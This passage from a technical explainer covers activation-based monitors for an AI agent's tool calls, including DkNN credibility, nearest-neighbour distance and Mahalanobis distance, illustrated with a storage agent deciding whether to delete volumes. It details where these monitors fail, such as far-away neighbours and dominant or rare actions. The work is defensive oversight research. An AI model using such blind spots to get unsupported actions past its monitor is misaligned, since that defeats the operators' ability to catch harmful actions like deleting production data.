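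The final layer has a different weakness, because the network uses it to choose the next token. Wu and colleagues tried to switch models from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' average states. At the final layer, this worked much like raising the score of the new tool's first token, and it never switched a model between get_weather and get_news, which start with the same token. In the middle layers, adding the difference changed more calls than raising the score did. If the storage agent has the commands delete_volume and delete_snapshot, its final-layer states for the two may be hard to tell apart.

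Layers in the middle of the network also tend to work best in comparisons of layers for detecting errors. Yeats and colleagues kept every fifth layer and got their best results from middle to late layers. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that the best layer for detecting false answers was always an intermediate one, but which one depended on the model and the data. However, when Tatsat and Shater predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B needed a tool, 13 of the 20 most informative features came from the last of the six layers they read.

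Developers therefore have to choose a layer for their own agent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a classifier on part of the training data and scores it on the rest. It does not use the test data to choose the layer, so the choice cannot inflate the test results.

Wang, Cao and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer without labels. They estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of features needed to describe its states, from the distances between each state and its two nearest neighbours. They pick the layer where this number first peaks, skipping small early peaks. In two models, classifiers on the chosen layers had average AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.853, against 0.725 and 0.846 when the researchers chose the layer by validation error. The method needs few resources,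 but a layer that suits a trained classifier may still be poor for counting neighbours.

A monitor can also combine layers, as Sun and colleagues did when they joined the vectors from every layer. This multiplies the storage needed, and layers with larger activations will dominate the distance unless developers rescale them.

Averaging over tokens helps with text the model has written but not with the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked a model to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions and measured how well similarities between the model's states matched similarities between the actual images. The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token. The average over the prompt scored 0.184. This result is directly relevant to a monitor that relies on distances, although matching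 images is a different task from matching actions.

Other ways of combining or choosing tokens have had mixed results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that scoring a text by its highest-scoring token was worse than using the last token in every comparison. But Wang, Cao and colleagues did better with the end of the first generated sentence than with the last token, because some models went on to repeat or contradict themselves. For an agent, the last token before the call is a reasonable start, and the average over its written reasoning is worth testing against it.

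### What counts as the same action

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, but an agent's tool call is free text. So developers have to decide which calls to treat as the same before the monitor can count how many neighbours led to the same action.

Suppose the storage agent is about to delete one of two volumes, and either deletion would have the same ten nearest neighbours. In seven of them, the agent deleted a test disk that had no copy. In two, it deleted a production disk after copying it, and in one it asked the administrator. The table shows how many of the ten support each deletion under different groupings.

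| Calls count as the same if they match in | Deleting an expired test disk, no copy | Deleting orders-prod, no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Full text of the call | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tool name, type of target and reversibility | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Matching by tool name is too coarse, because deleting test disks then counts as support for erasing customers' orders. The problem is worse for a coding agent that does nearly everything through one tool for running commands, since listing files and wiping a disk would be treated as the same action.

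Matching the full text of a call is too strict. Each volume has its own identifier and the agent can delete it only once, so no deletion would ever have support. Healy and colleagues used a similarly strict rule, requiring the same function name and arguments after standardizing their format. That made sense for them because they had a correct call to compare with each prediction, but a monitor has to compare calls from different situations.

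The two deletions differ in the type of target and in whether they can be undone, but the monitor needs reliable information on both points. A volume's name or label may be wrong, and whether a deletion can be undone depends on the system. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway allowed deletions made through its website to be undone for a limited time, but not those made by programs, so the same deletion would have belonged in a different group depending on how it was made.

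Tatsat and Shater used keywords to group actions by consequence alone. Mostly read-only calls were low risk, limited writing was medium risk, and logging in, sending external messages or running dangerous commands was high risk. Their classifier for these groups transferred less well to another benchmark than their classifier for whether a tool was needed, partly because they had to fit the new tools into the old groups. A firm that adds tools will also have to revise its groups.

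Finer groups also contain fewer examples. Five tools, four types of target and two levels of reversibility give up to 40 groups, and some will be nearly empty even in a large log. The level of detail also affects how similar two sets of behaviour appear. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 language models as agents using several measures, from the mix of action types to finer details, and closely matched agents looked more or less similar depending on the measure. Developers should decide on the groups before they compute calibration scores, since changing the groups changes every score.

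### Checking the space before use

Once developers have chosen examples, a layer and groups, they can test whether close states lead to similar actions. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) introduced a measure of this for robots called Local Action Consistency (LAC). The paper studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

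For a held-out decision q, the measure is

LAC(q) = 1 − D_near / D_task.

D_near is the average squared difference between the movements that follow q and those that follow its k nearest neighbours. D_task is the same average over all stored examples of the task. Grachev and colleagues set k to 8 and average the result over many held-out decisions. A LAC of 1 means the neighbours' movements are identical to those after q, while 0 means the neighbours are no better a guide than any other example of the task.

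LAC is a demanding test because it compares the neighbours with other examples of the same task. If the storage agent's neighbours all came from cleanup jobs, they might all have led to deletion just because most cleanup steps are deletions. One could adapt LAC to an agent's tool calls by replacing the squared difference with the share of examples that led to a different action from the held-out one. If 10% of the neighbours and 60% of the other examples of the same task led to a different action, LAC is 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83.

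Grachev and colleagues tested how well neighbours alone could control a robot. They stored about 137,000 states from 1,693 demonstrations of 40 simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. At each decision, their system found the stored states nearest to the current one and carried out a weighted average of the movements that had followed them. With image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, it completed 88.7% of 2,000 attempts. Adding the instruction, the robot's position and recent history raised this to 91.7%. A version with image features adjusted to improve LAC reached 93.0%, compared with 97.7% for the best of nine public VLAs.

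The VLAs' movements also stayed close to the demonstrations. The average of eight neighbours explained 63% to 93% of the variation, compared with 78% for held-out demonstrations. Stored examples can therefore account for much of a trained model's behaviour when they cover the tasks densely. Grachev and colleagues caution that this may not hold for sparser data or for tasks that require new movements.

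LAC had a correlation of 0.78 with how well retrieval worked across different features. It was less good at ranking features of similar quality, and the rank correlation was only 0.61. It is therefore more useful for detecting bad features than for choosing between good ones. For example, retrieval with the internal states of the VLA π0 succeeded 86.9% of the time before fine-tuning on LIBERO and only 17.9% afterwards. The fine-tuned states had an LAC of 0.55, while all the other sets of features scored between 0.76 and 0.88. Their nearest neighbours still came from the right task but often from the wrong stage of it, so checking only whether neighbours belonged to the same task would have missed the problem.

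When Grachev and colleagues left out the instruction, success on ten tasks that share one scene fell from 97.6% to 8.8%. The storage agent's decision state also has to reflect what the user asked for, or the monitor will find neighbours whose actions were right for a different request. Grachev and colleagues also allowed at most one neighbour from each demonstration, and this rule was among the settings that mattered most. Successive steps of an agent's run can be nearly identical, so without such a rule ten supporting neighbours might all come from a single approved job.

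A high average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 held-out decisions concern production volumes and that every neighbour of those ten led to the wrong action. If neighbours disagree 10% of the time on the other 990 decisions, LAC falls only from 0.83 to 0.82. Developers should also compute LAC separately for production volumes and for any other group of decisions where a mistake would be serious.

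## Scoring an action by the labels of its nearest neighbours

When close states lead to similar actions, a monitor can score a pending action by counting how many of the nearest training examples are paired with a different action. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel designed for image classifiers, makes this kind of count at every layer of the network for every possible label. The same procedure works for an agent if actions replace labels.

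### The DkNN algorithm

After training, the developers run the network on every training example and store each layer's output together with the example's label. They also set aside a labelled calibration set. For a new input z, DkNN takes these steps:

1. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose stored outputs are closest to the layer's output for z.
2. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a label other than j. This count is the nonconformity score α(z, j).
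3. It computes the empirical p-value of each label from α(z, j) and the calibration scores, which are the same counts for the calibration examples and their true labels.
4. It predicts the label with the largest p-value.
5. It also reports the prediction's credibility, which is that largest p-value, and its confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

If Ω_λ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ and A is the collection of calibration scores, the two formulas are

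α(z, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

p_j(z) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(z, j)}| / |A|.

Papernot and McDaniel check the neighbours' labels at every layer because, when a network mislabels an image, its representation of the image must change at some layer from resembling the right class to resembling a wrong one. The neighbours' labels then differ between layers, so no single label matches all of them.

### A deletion with 100 neighbours

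Suppose the storage agent is about to delete a volume. The monitor, which the developers have calibrated on 500 past decisions, reads four layers and finds 25 neighbours at each. The table shows which actions followed the neighbouring states and each action's resulting score.

| | Delete | Copy | Ask | Enlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Layer 16 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Layer 24 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
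| Layer 32 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All layers | 38 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Nonconformity score | 62 | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| Calibration scores at least as high | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| p-value | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0 |

Of the 100 neighbours, 62 led to something other than a deletion. Only 9 of the 500 calibration scores are at least that high, so the p-value for a deletion is 9/500 = 0.018. This is the largest p-value of any action, so DkNN would also predict a deletion, with a credibility of 0.018. The second-largest p-value is 0.008, so the confidence is 1 − 0.008 = 0.992.

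The two numbers differ so much because confidence depends on the best-supported alternative to the predicted action, while credibility compares the predicted action with ordinary decisions. Deleting the volume has more support than copying it, but far less than the agent's actions usually have.

Confidence is of little use in this monitor. Each of the 100 neighbours can match at most one action, so any two actions' scores add up to at least 100, and the second-best action always scores at least 50. If only 20 of the 500 calibration scores reach 50, confidence can never fall below 0.96, even when the neighbours are evenly split between deleting and copying. Papernot and McDaniel also measured high confidence on a large majority of their images, and concentrated on credibility. In the evenly split case, credibility would be 0.04. Low credibility can therefore mean either that the decision is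 a close call between familiar options or that it is unlike the examples.

Credibility can also be the p-value of a different action from the agent's. If all 62 disagreeing neighbours had led to a copy, copying would score only 38. If 40 calibration scores were at least that high, DkNN would predict a copy with a credibility of 0.08, and a monitor that stops actions when credibility is below 0.05 would let the deletion through. A monitor should therefore check the p-value of the action the agent is about to take, which for the deletion is still 0.018.

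At layer 32 alone, 14 of the 25 neighbours led to a deletion, but the earlier layers lower the overall share. This does not bias the p-value, because the calibration scores use the same layers. But if an early layer mostly reflects the wording of the request, its neighbours add noise to every score and make weak support harder to detect. *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2022) reduces this problem in a variant of DkNN by giving less weight to layers where examples of different classes lie close together.

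### Tests on images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN in 2018 on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 43 types of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours per layer, with 750 calibration images for each of the first two tasks and 850 for the traffic signs. Replacing the network's predictions with DkNN's barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

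They then gave two of the networks images unlike their training data. The table compares DkNN's average credibility with the average softmax confidence, the probability the network itself assigns to its predicted label.

| Training data | New images | Softmax confidence | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters from A to J | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
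| House numbers | Animals and objects (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

The comparison makes DkNN look better than it is, because the two percentages are on different scales. Softmax confidence was above 80% for nearly all ordinary test images, whereas credibility is a p-value, which for ordinary examples should spread from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5. The better measure is how far credibility falls from its usual level. When Lehmann and Ebner reran DkNN, average credibility fell from 0.80 on ordinary digits to 0.08 on Japanese characters, and from 0.50 on house numbers to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 images. When they trained on CIFAR-10 instead, it fell from 0.53 on CIFAR-10 images to 0.22 on house numbers.

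Those are large drops, but an average doesn't show how many images a monitor would stop. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would let through every image with a credibility above 0.05. Since credibility is a p-value and can't exceed 1, an average of 0.15 means that more than a tenth of the images would get through, and an average of 0.22 means that at least 18% would.

Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to find errors in the test data. They looked for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one, and the examples they show are all mislabelled or ambiguous. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar use for text. A firm could search its approval log for approved deletions whose neighbours strongly support another action, and recheck those first. This would find isolated mistakes but not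 a habit such as deleting unused archives.

The neighbours themselves can help a person understand a decision. A widely used image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Other researchers had linked this error to racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images with that label and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players. The ball had evidently contributed to the label, though this does not rule out bias. An administrator who receives an alarm could similarly check whether the closest past deletions were all of test disks.

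### Text and language models

*Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied DkNN to six text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues stored the network's own predictions as labels, whereas Papernot and McDaniel stored the true labels. Storing predictions would hide an agent's consistent mistakes.

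Wallace and colleagues also removed words one at a time to see which removals reduced the share of neighbours with the predicted label. In film reviews averaging 20 words, this picked out 3.7 words per review. Using the network's confidence instead picked out 5.8 words, including irrelevant ones such as "about" and "movie". But if a review expressed the same opinion in several ways, removing any one word made little difference, and the neighbour method sometimes picked out nothing.

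Developers could remove parts of an agent's input in the same way. If support for a deletion stays the same when they remove the user's request, it must come from something else, such as the volume being idle. The neighbours are then poor evidence that the user wanted the deletion. The redundancy problem applies here too, since the agent may have repeated the request in its notes.

*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) extended this work to fine-tuned language models. The neighbours of misclassified texts revealed misleading patterns that the models had learned from their training data. The paper also improved predictions by combining the model's output with the neighbours' labels.

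DkNN gives every disagreeing neighbour the same weight. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) instead tests whether the mix of labels at each layer is normal for the predicted class. Suppose ordinary deletions often have copies among their neighbours but almost never have enlargements. Seven enlargements among a deletion's neighbours would then be a stronger warning than seven copies, though DkNN would add 7 to the score in both cases.

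Correct but rare labels can also look unsupported. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, computed p-values from the neighbours of internal states in the BERT and RoBERTa families of language models. In a test of grammatical acceptability, the smallest model's p-value for the label "unacceptable" never exceeded about 0.25 when that label was correct. Calibrating each label separately reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

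DkNN's count makes this problem unavoidable for very rare actions. If the storage agent's reference set has only eight examples of restoring a backup, at least 17 of a new restoration's 25 neighbours at each layer must have a different label. The restoration then scores at least 68, which is worse than the deletion's 62, even when restoring the backup is appropriate.

### When all the neighbours are far away

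Like the simpler count of ten neighbours, DkNN ignores distance, and checking more layers does not fix this. Suppose the firm adopts an unfamiliar type of storage, and all 100 neighbours are far away but led to deletions. The pending deletion then scores 0. Every calibration score is at least 0, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

This outcome is often avoided for unfamiliar images because, as Lehmann and Ebner explain, their neighbours tend to belong to one class at one layer and another class at the next. This inconsistency shows that the image is unusual. The method works less well if one action dominates the reference set. With ten equally common digits, about 90 of 100 randomly chosen neighbours would have a different label from the one being checked. If 80% of an agent's stored decisions are deletions, only about 20 of 100 random neighbours would be something other than a deletion,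 so deleting would look fairly well supported in almost any situation.

Some newer scores also fail to show when all the neighbours are far away. Vellore and Jha divide the average distance to the nearest examples with the candidate label by the average distance to the nearest examples with other labels. The ratio is 0.5 whether these distances are 0.1 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 1.2. *DANCE* (2026) scores a label by the rank of the nearest neighbour that has it. If the nearest stored state led to a deletion, deleting gets the best possible score no matter how far away that state is.

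### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest remedy is to measure the distance that DkNN leaves out. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each vector to length 1 and compute

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector and the bars stand for straight-line distance. An input counts as unfamiliar if r_k exceeds a threshold, which they typically set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

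*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to find the threshold from the reference set, without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. One computes r_k for every stored example and sorts the results. With 10,000 stored examples and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

Sun and colleagues measured what share of unfamiliar images still passed at a threshold that let 95% of familiar ones through. For a network given standard training on CIFAR-10, the average over five sets of unfamiliar images was 29%. It fell to 11% with contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images in the same class. On the larger ImageNet data set, the share was 55% with standard training and 38% with contrastive training. In all four cases, more unfamiliar images passed detectors based on Mahalanobis distance,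 which measures how far a vector is from an average and allows for how the data vary.

The method detects some kinds of unfamiliar input much better than others. With the usual training on ImageNet, only 11% of images of textures passed as familiar, but 78% of images of places did. An agent's new situations may resemble its old ones more closely than textures resemble the ImageNet training images, which would make them harder to detect.

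Scaling the vectors to the same length was essential. With contrastive training on ImageNet, it lowered the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors, so without scaling, their vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

In the same test, a random 1% of the training images worked almost as well as the full set when k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. With the sample, 39% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar, compared with 38% with the full set. A monitor may therefore need only a modest sample to judge whether a state is familiar. But such a sample would probably contain none of the eight restorations, so it would be poorly suited to judging support for rare actions.

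Distance alone ignores the action the agent is about to take. One way to include it is to measure the distance to the k-th nearest state that led to the same action. This resembles the check in Plaut and colleagues' rule but requires k matches instead of one. It can fail when much closer states led to a different action. Suppose k is 10, 100 stored states within 0.05 of the current one led to copies, and the tenth-nearest state that led to a deletion is 0.15 away. A threshold of 0.20 would allow a deletion, even though the closest examples all led to copies.

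Developers can instead require a pending action to pass both DkNN's count and a distance check. In this example, the count would flag the deletion, and the distance check would flag the unfamiliar type of storage. Using both checks can cause more false alarms. If each stops 5% of ordinary decisions, together they can stop up to 10%.

### Weighting neighbours by their distance

A monitor can also combine distance and action in a single score by giving closer neighbours more weight. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, do this for vision-language-action models, which control robots. They read the state just before the part of the network that produces the movement and measure cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight

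w = exp(−d/τ),

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls. For models that choose from a list of discrete actions, the "training support degree" of an action is the total weight of the neighbours with that action, divided by the total weight of all the neighbours.

For the storage agent, suppose τ = 0.1, the nearest state led to a deletion and is 0.1 away, and the next two led to copies and are both 0.3 away. The weights are 0.37, 0.05 and 0.05, so the deletion's support is 0.37/0.47 = 0.79. With an unweighted count, its support would be only 1/3.

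Other models output continuous movements, which rarely match a stored one exactly, so each neighbour contributes its weight multiplied by exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ). Here a is the proposed movement, b is the movement in the stored example, and γ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks as the two differ. If γ is 1 square centimetre, a neighbour whose movement differs by 1 cm contributes 37% of its weight, and one that differs by 2 cm contributes 2%.

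This score still has the blind spot, because dividing by the total weight cancels the effect of moving every neighbour away by the same distance. If the three neighbours in the example were at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 instead, each weight would shrink by the same factor and the deletion's support would still be 0.79. If all the neighbours led to deletions, it would be 1 at any distance. Dividing by the number of neighbours instead of their total weight makes support fall with distance. The deletion's support would then be 0.12 in the original example and 0.00004 with the more distant neighbours. These values have no natural scale, but calibration scores can show which ones are normal.

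Liao and colleagues use the score to find difficult test scenes before deployment, not to stop a robot while it works. They generate random scenes, select those where the model's action has the weakest support relative to the alternatives, and remove near-duplicates. In simulation, three models failed 1,108 of 1,200 selected tests (92%).

That figure is less impressive because most random scenes also caused failures. When two of the models were compared, 90.4% of the selected tests failed, against 83.6% of tests from the random generator alone. Removing near-duplicates may account for some of the difference. Liao and colleagues also did not report how often the models failed in well-supported scenes, and without that rate we can't judge how well the score works as an alarm.

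Liao and colleagues had another AI model plan corrections for the selected failures, then fine-tuned the robot models on the corrected runs that succeeded. The fine-tuned models had a 57% success rate on new simulated tests, compared with 8% for the original models on the earlier tests. On a real robot, one of the fine-tuned models completed 46 of 80 tasks, all of which the original had failed.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested neighbours as a live warning signal in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, with mixed results. They labelled stored robot states by whether the attempt had failed or succeeded. One of their baselines scored each new state by how much closer it was to the failures than to the successes. They measured the average share of failures it caught in time, over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.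 Random alarms would score at most 20%. The baseline scored 45% to 73% on tasks in the stored data but only 8% to 29% on new tasks, where it was below 20% in three of the six settings. A small neural network trained on the same kind of states scored 26% to 48% on the new tasks.

The neighbour search also needed about 3 GB of memory. It took 13 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor and 369 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is nearly all of the 400 milliseconds between the simulated robot's decisions.

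## Scoring an action by Mahalanobis distance

A monitor can reduce the examples to their mean and covariance so that it doesn't have to store and search them all. The mean is the centre of the recorded states, and the covariance describes how they spread out around it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new state lies from the mean, relative to how much the examples vary in that direction. For states of 4,096 numbers, the covariance takes up about 67 MB regardless of the number of examples, while a million stored states take up 8.2 GB.

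### From mean and covariance to a distance

The natural way to measure how far a single number x lies from the mean μ is in standard deviations. The square of this distance is (x − μ)²/σ², where σ² is the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. If a state consists of several numbers that vary independently, its squared distance is the sum of these terms.

Suppose the storage agent's decision states had only two numbers, and the states recorded before deletions have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

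D²(3, 0) = 3²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 2.25

D²(0, 3) = 0²/4 + 3²/0.25 = 36.

The point (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and (0, 3) is 6.

The numbers in a real decision state often rise and fall together. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, captures this. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and the general formula is

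D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) has one of 20. The second distance is larger because the two numbers are strongly correlated, so a state in which they move in opposite directions is unusual.

One can also rotate the axes until the coordinates no longer vary together. The new axes are called principal components, and the formula becomes a simple sum again:

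D²(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the deviation along component i and λᵢ is the variance along it. A small deviation can therefore add a lot to the score if the examples hardly vary in that direction.

If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many dimensions), the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, 95% of ordinary states score below 5.99. About a third score above 2.25, but only about one in 66 million scores above 36. A monitor could take its threshold from this distribution without a calibration set, but the false-alarm rate would be right only if the states were Gaussian.

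### One mean per action

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) turned this distance into a popular detector for image classifiers. The method computes a mean for each class, such as cats or trucks, and a single covariance for all classes, based on how far each example lies from its own class mean. An image's score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

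The reason for using a single covariance comes from a classifier's last step, which computes a weighted sum of features for each class and turns these sums into probabilities. Gaussian classes with the same covariance produce probabilities of exactly this form, so the features might be distributed that way. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that labelling images by their nearest class mean works as well as the network's own output, or better, and cites this as support for the assumption.

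Lee and colleagues also changed each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, computed a score at every layer, and combined the scores with a small trained classifier. Layer scores are easy to compute for an agent's actions too, but the image adjustment doesn't work on text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

For an agent, developers can compute one mean per action, but a monitor that measures support has to use the mean of the action the agent is about to take, rather than the nearest mean. Suppose the states before deletions have their mean at (0, 0), those before copies have theirs at (0, 3), and both groups have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The agent is about to delete a volume, and its state is (0, 2.8). The nearest mean is the one for copies, at a squared distance of 0.16, so under the nearest-mean rule the state looks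 familiar. Its squared distance to the mean for deletions is 31.4.

### A small mismatch among thousands of numbers

In two dimensions, a score of 31.4 stands out. But suppose the decision state has 4,096 numbers and deletions differ from copies in only one of them. For ordinary Gaussian states, the other 4,095 numbers add about 4,095 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. The mismatch raises the score to roughly 4,126, well within the normal range.

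Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a related weakness in classifiers. They found that the distance is very good at detecting inputs that differ from the training data in both content and style, but often misses those with similar content. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the training examples regardless of class. For an agent's action a, the score is

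RD(x, a) = D²ₐ(x) − D²₀(x),

where D²ₐ uses the mean for action a and D²₀ uses the mean and covariance of all the stored states together.

Numbers that have the same distribution before every action contribute equally to both distances, so they cancel out. If half the stored states led to deletions and half to copies, the one number that differs has an overall mean of 1.5 and an overall variance of 2.5. The pending deletion then scores 31.4 − 0.7 = 30.7, while a state exactly at the mean for deletions scores −0.9. The mismatch is visible again, but the score is a poor measure of whether the state as a whole is familiar. A monitor could use D²₀ separately to check familiarity.

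If developers have recorded failures, they can subtract the distance to those failures instead. Podolinsky and colleagues describe a baseline from *SAFE* (2025), a method for detecting failures in robots, that takes a state's distance to a Gaussian fitted to successful attempts and subtracts its distance to one fitted to failed attempts. This comes closer to measuring whether something is going wrong, but only for kinds of failure that resemble the recorded ones.

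*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) gives further reason to doubt that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows how well training examples support a particular action. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes and tested how well the distance separates these images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.94 whether they used one mean per class or a single mean for all ten classes.

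A simple classifier given only the nine highest-variance principal components of the network's 512 labelled 94.1% of the images correctly, as many as with all 512, but the distance had an AUROC of only 0.88 with those nine. With the other 503, the classifier labelled only 20.5% of the images correctly, but the distance had an AUROC of 0.94. The distance therefore detected unusual images mostly through information that is of little use for choosing a label.

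A large distance for an agent's action may similarly reflect something unrelated to the action, and irrelevant features can make the distance useless. The house numbers were an unfamiliar kind of image, so this comparison doesn't show whether the distance to a particular class can reveal that a familiar image has the wrong label. Detecting a wrong label would be closer to detecting an unsupported action.

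### Few examples and vectors of different lengths

A covariance estimated from n examples describes variation in at most n − 1 directions. The storage agent's reference set contains only eight examples of restoring a backup, so a covariance estimated from them alone would have zero variance in at least 4,089 of 4,096 directions. The matrix would then have no inverse, which the formula requires.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, met this problem in chatbots that have to recognize requests of an unknown kind. Their language model represented each request as 768 numbers, and they had five examples of each known kind. They improved the estimate by shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

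Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α was 0.1. A direction in which the examples don't vary at all then gets a tenth of the average variance instead of zero.

On a data set of spoken-assistant requests called ROSTD, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The gain was larger, from 0.71 to 0.95, when the requests were merged into three kinds, leaving 15 examples in total. With 150 kinds and 750 examples, shrinkage hardly mattered. Setting all covariances to zero worked nearly as well as shrinkage on most of the data sets.

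Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.99 by estimating the covariance from 30,000 ROSTD requests, even though the language model had been trained on only five examples of each kind. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 requests. Developers can therefore estimate a shared covariance from the agent's whole log and use the few examples of a rare action only to estimate that action's mean.

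This could make rare actions easier to score than with DkNN, where eight restorations can never fill 25 places among the neighbours. But a mean based on eight examples is imprecise, and its errors add up across many dimensions. For n examples and d dimensions, the expected squared distance of a new, ordinary state is d(1 + 1/n). With eight examples and 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,608 instead of 4,096, an increase of more than five standard deviations, so almost every restoration would look abnormal. Dividing the squared distance by 1 + 1/n corrects this if the states are Gaussian and the covariance is accurate. Reducing the states to 50 principal components also makes the error much smaller relative to ordinary variation.

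A more recent variant, Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ (2025), scales every vector to the same length before computing the means and covariance, so the distance depends only on the vector's direction. Sun, Ming and colleagues found the same scaling essential for the nearest-neighbour method, so developers should test it with both methods.

### When good behaviour forms several clusters

Mahalanobis distance models states as a single Gaussian cloud, densest at its centre, but good behaviour may form several separate clusters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists the single-Gaussian assumption as a main limitation of the distance, along with its sensitivity to errors in the covariance.

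Suppose half the storage agent's past deletions were of test disks, with states around (−5, 0), and half of expired backups, with states around (5, 0). In each cluster, both numbers have a variance of 1. Together, the deletions have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 26 and 1. A typical deletion of an expired backup, at (5, 0), has a squared distance of 25/26 ≈ 0.96. A state at (0, 0) has a distance of zero, the best possible score, even though it is five standard deviations from the centre of either cluster and the agent has probably never deleted anything in a similar state.

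Measuring distance to neighbours works better in this case. The closest deletions are well away from (0, 0), so a limit on the distance to the k-th neighbour can catch the new deletion. This may partly explain why Mahalanobis detectors missed more unfamiliar images than neighbour detectors did in all four of Sun, Ming and colleagues' comparisons.

Another remedy is to fit a Gaussian to each cluster. Developers can use groups they already have, such as deletions of test disks and deletions of backups, or find clusters with an algorithm such as k-means. K-means repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest of k centres, then moves each centre to the average of its states. Podolinsky and colleagues scored states by their distance to the nearest k-means centre in one of the baselines they tested. Using more clusters fits the data better but leaves fewer examples for fitting each Gaussian.

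Kamoi and Kobayashi's single Gaussian worked well even though it covered ten classes of image. The house numbers it was tested on differed from the training images in directions where all ten classes vary little, so it did not matter much that the Gaussian also covered the gaps between classes. The gaps matter more when a new state differs from the old ones only in the directions that separate the clusters, which may happen when an agent combines familiar tasks in a new way.

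### Policies that play Atari games

In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied Mahalanobis distance to reinforcement-learning policies, networks that learn by trial and error which action to take. Their method, MDX, computes a separate mean and covariance for each action. They tested it on simple control tasks, Atari games and simulated driving.

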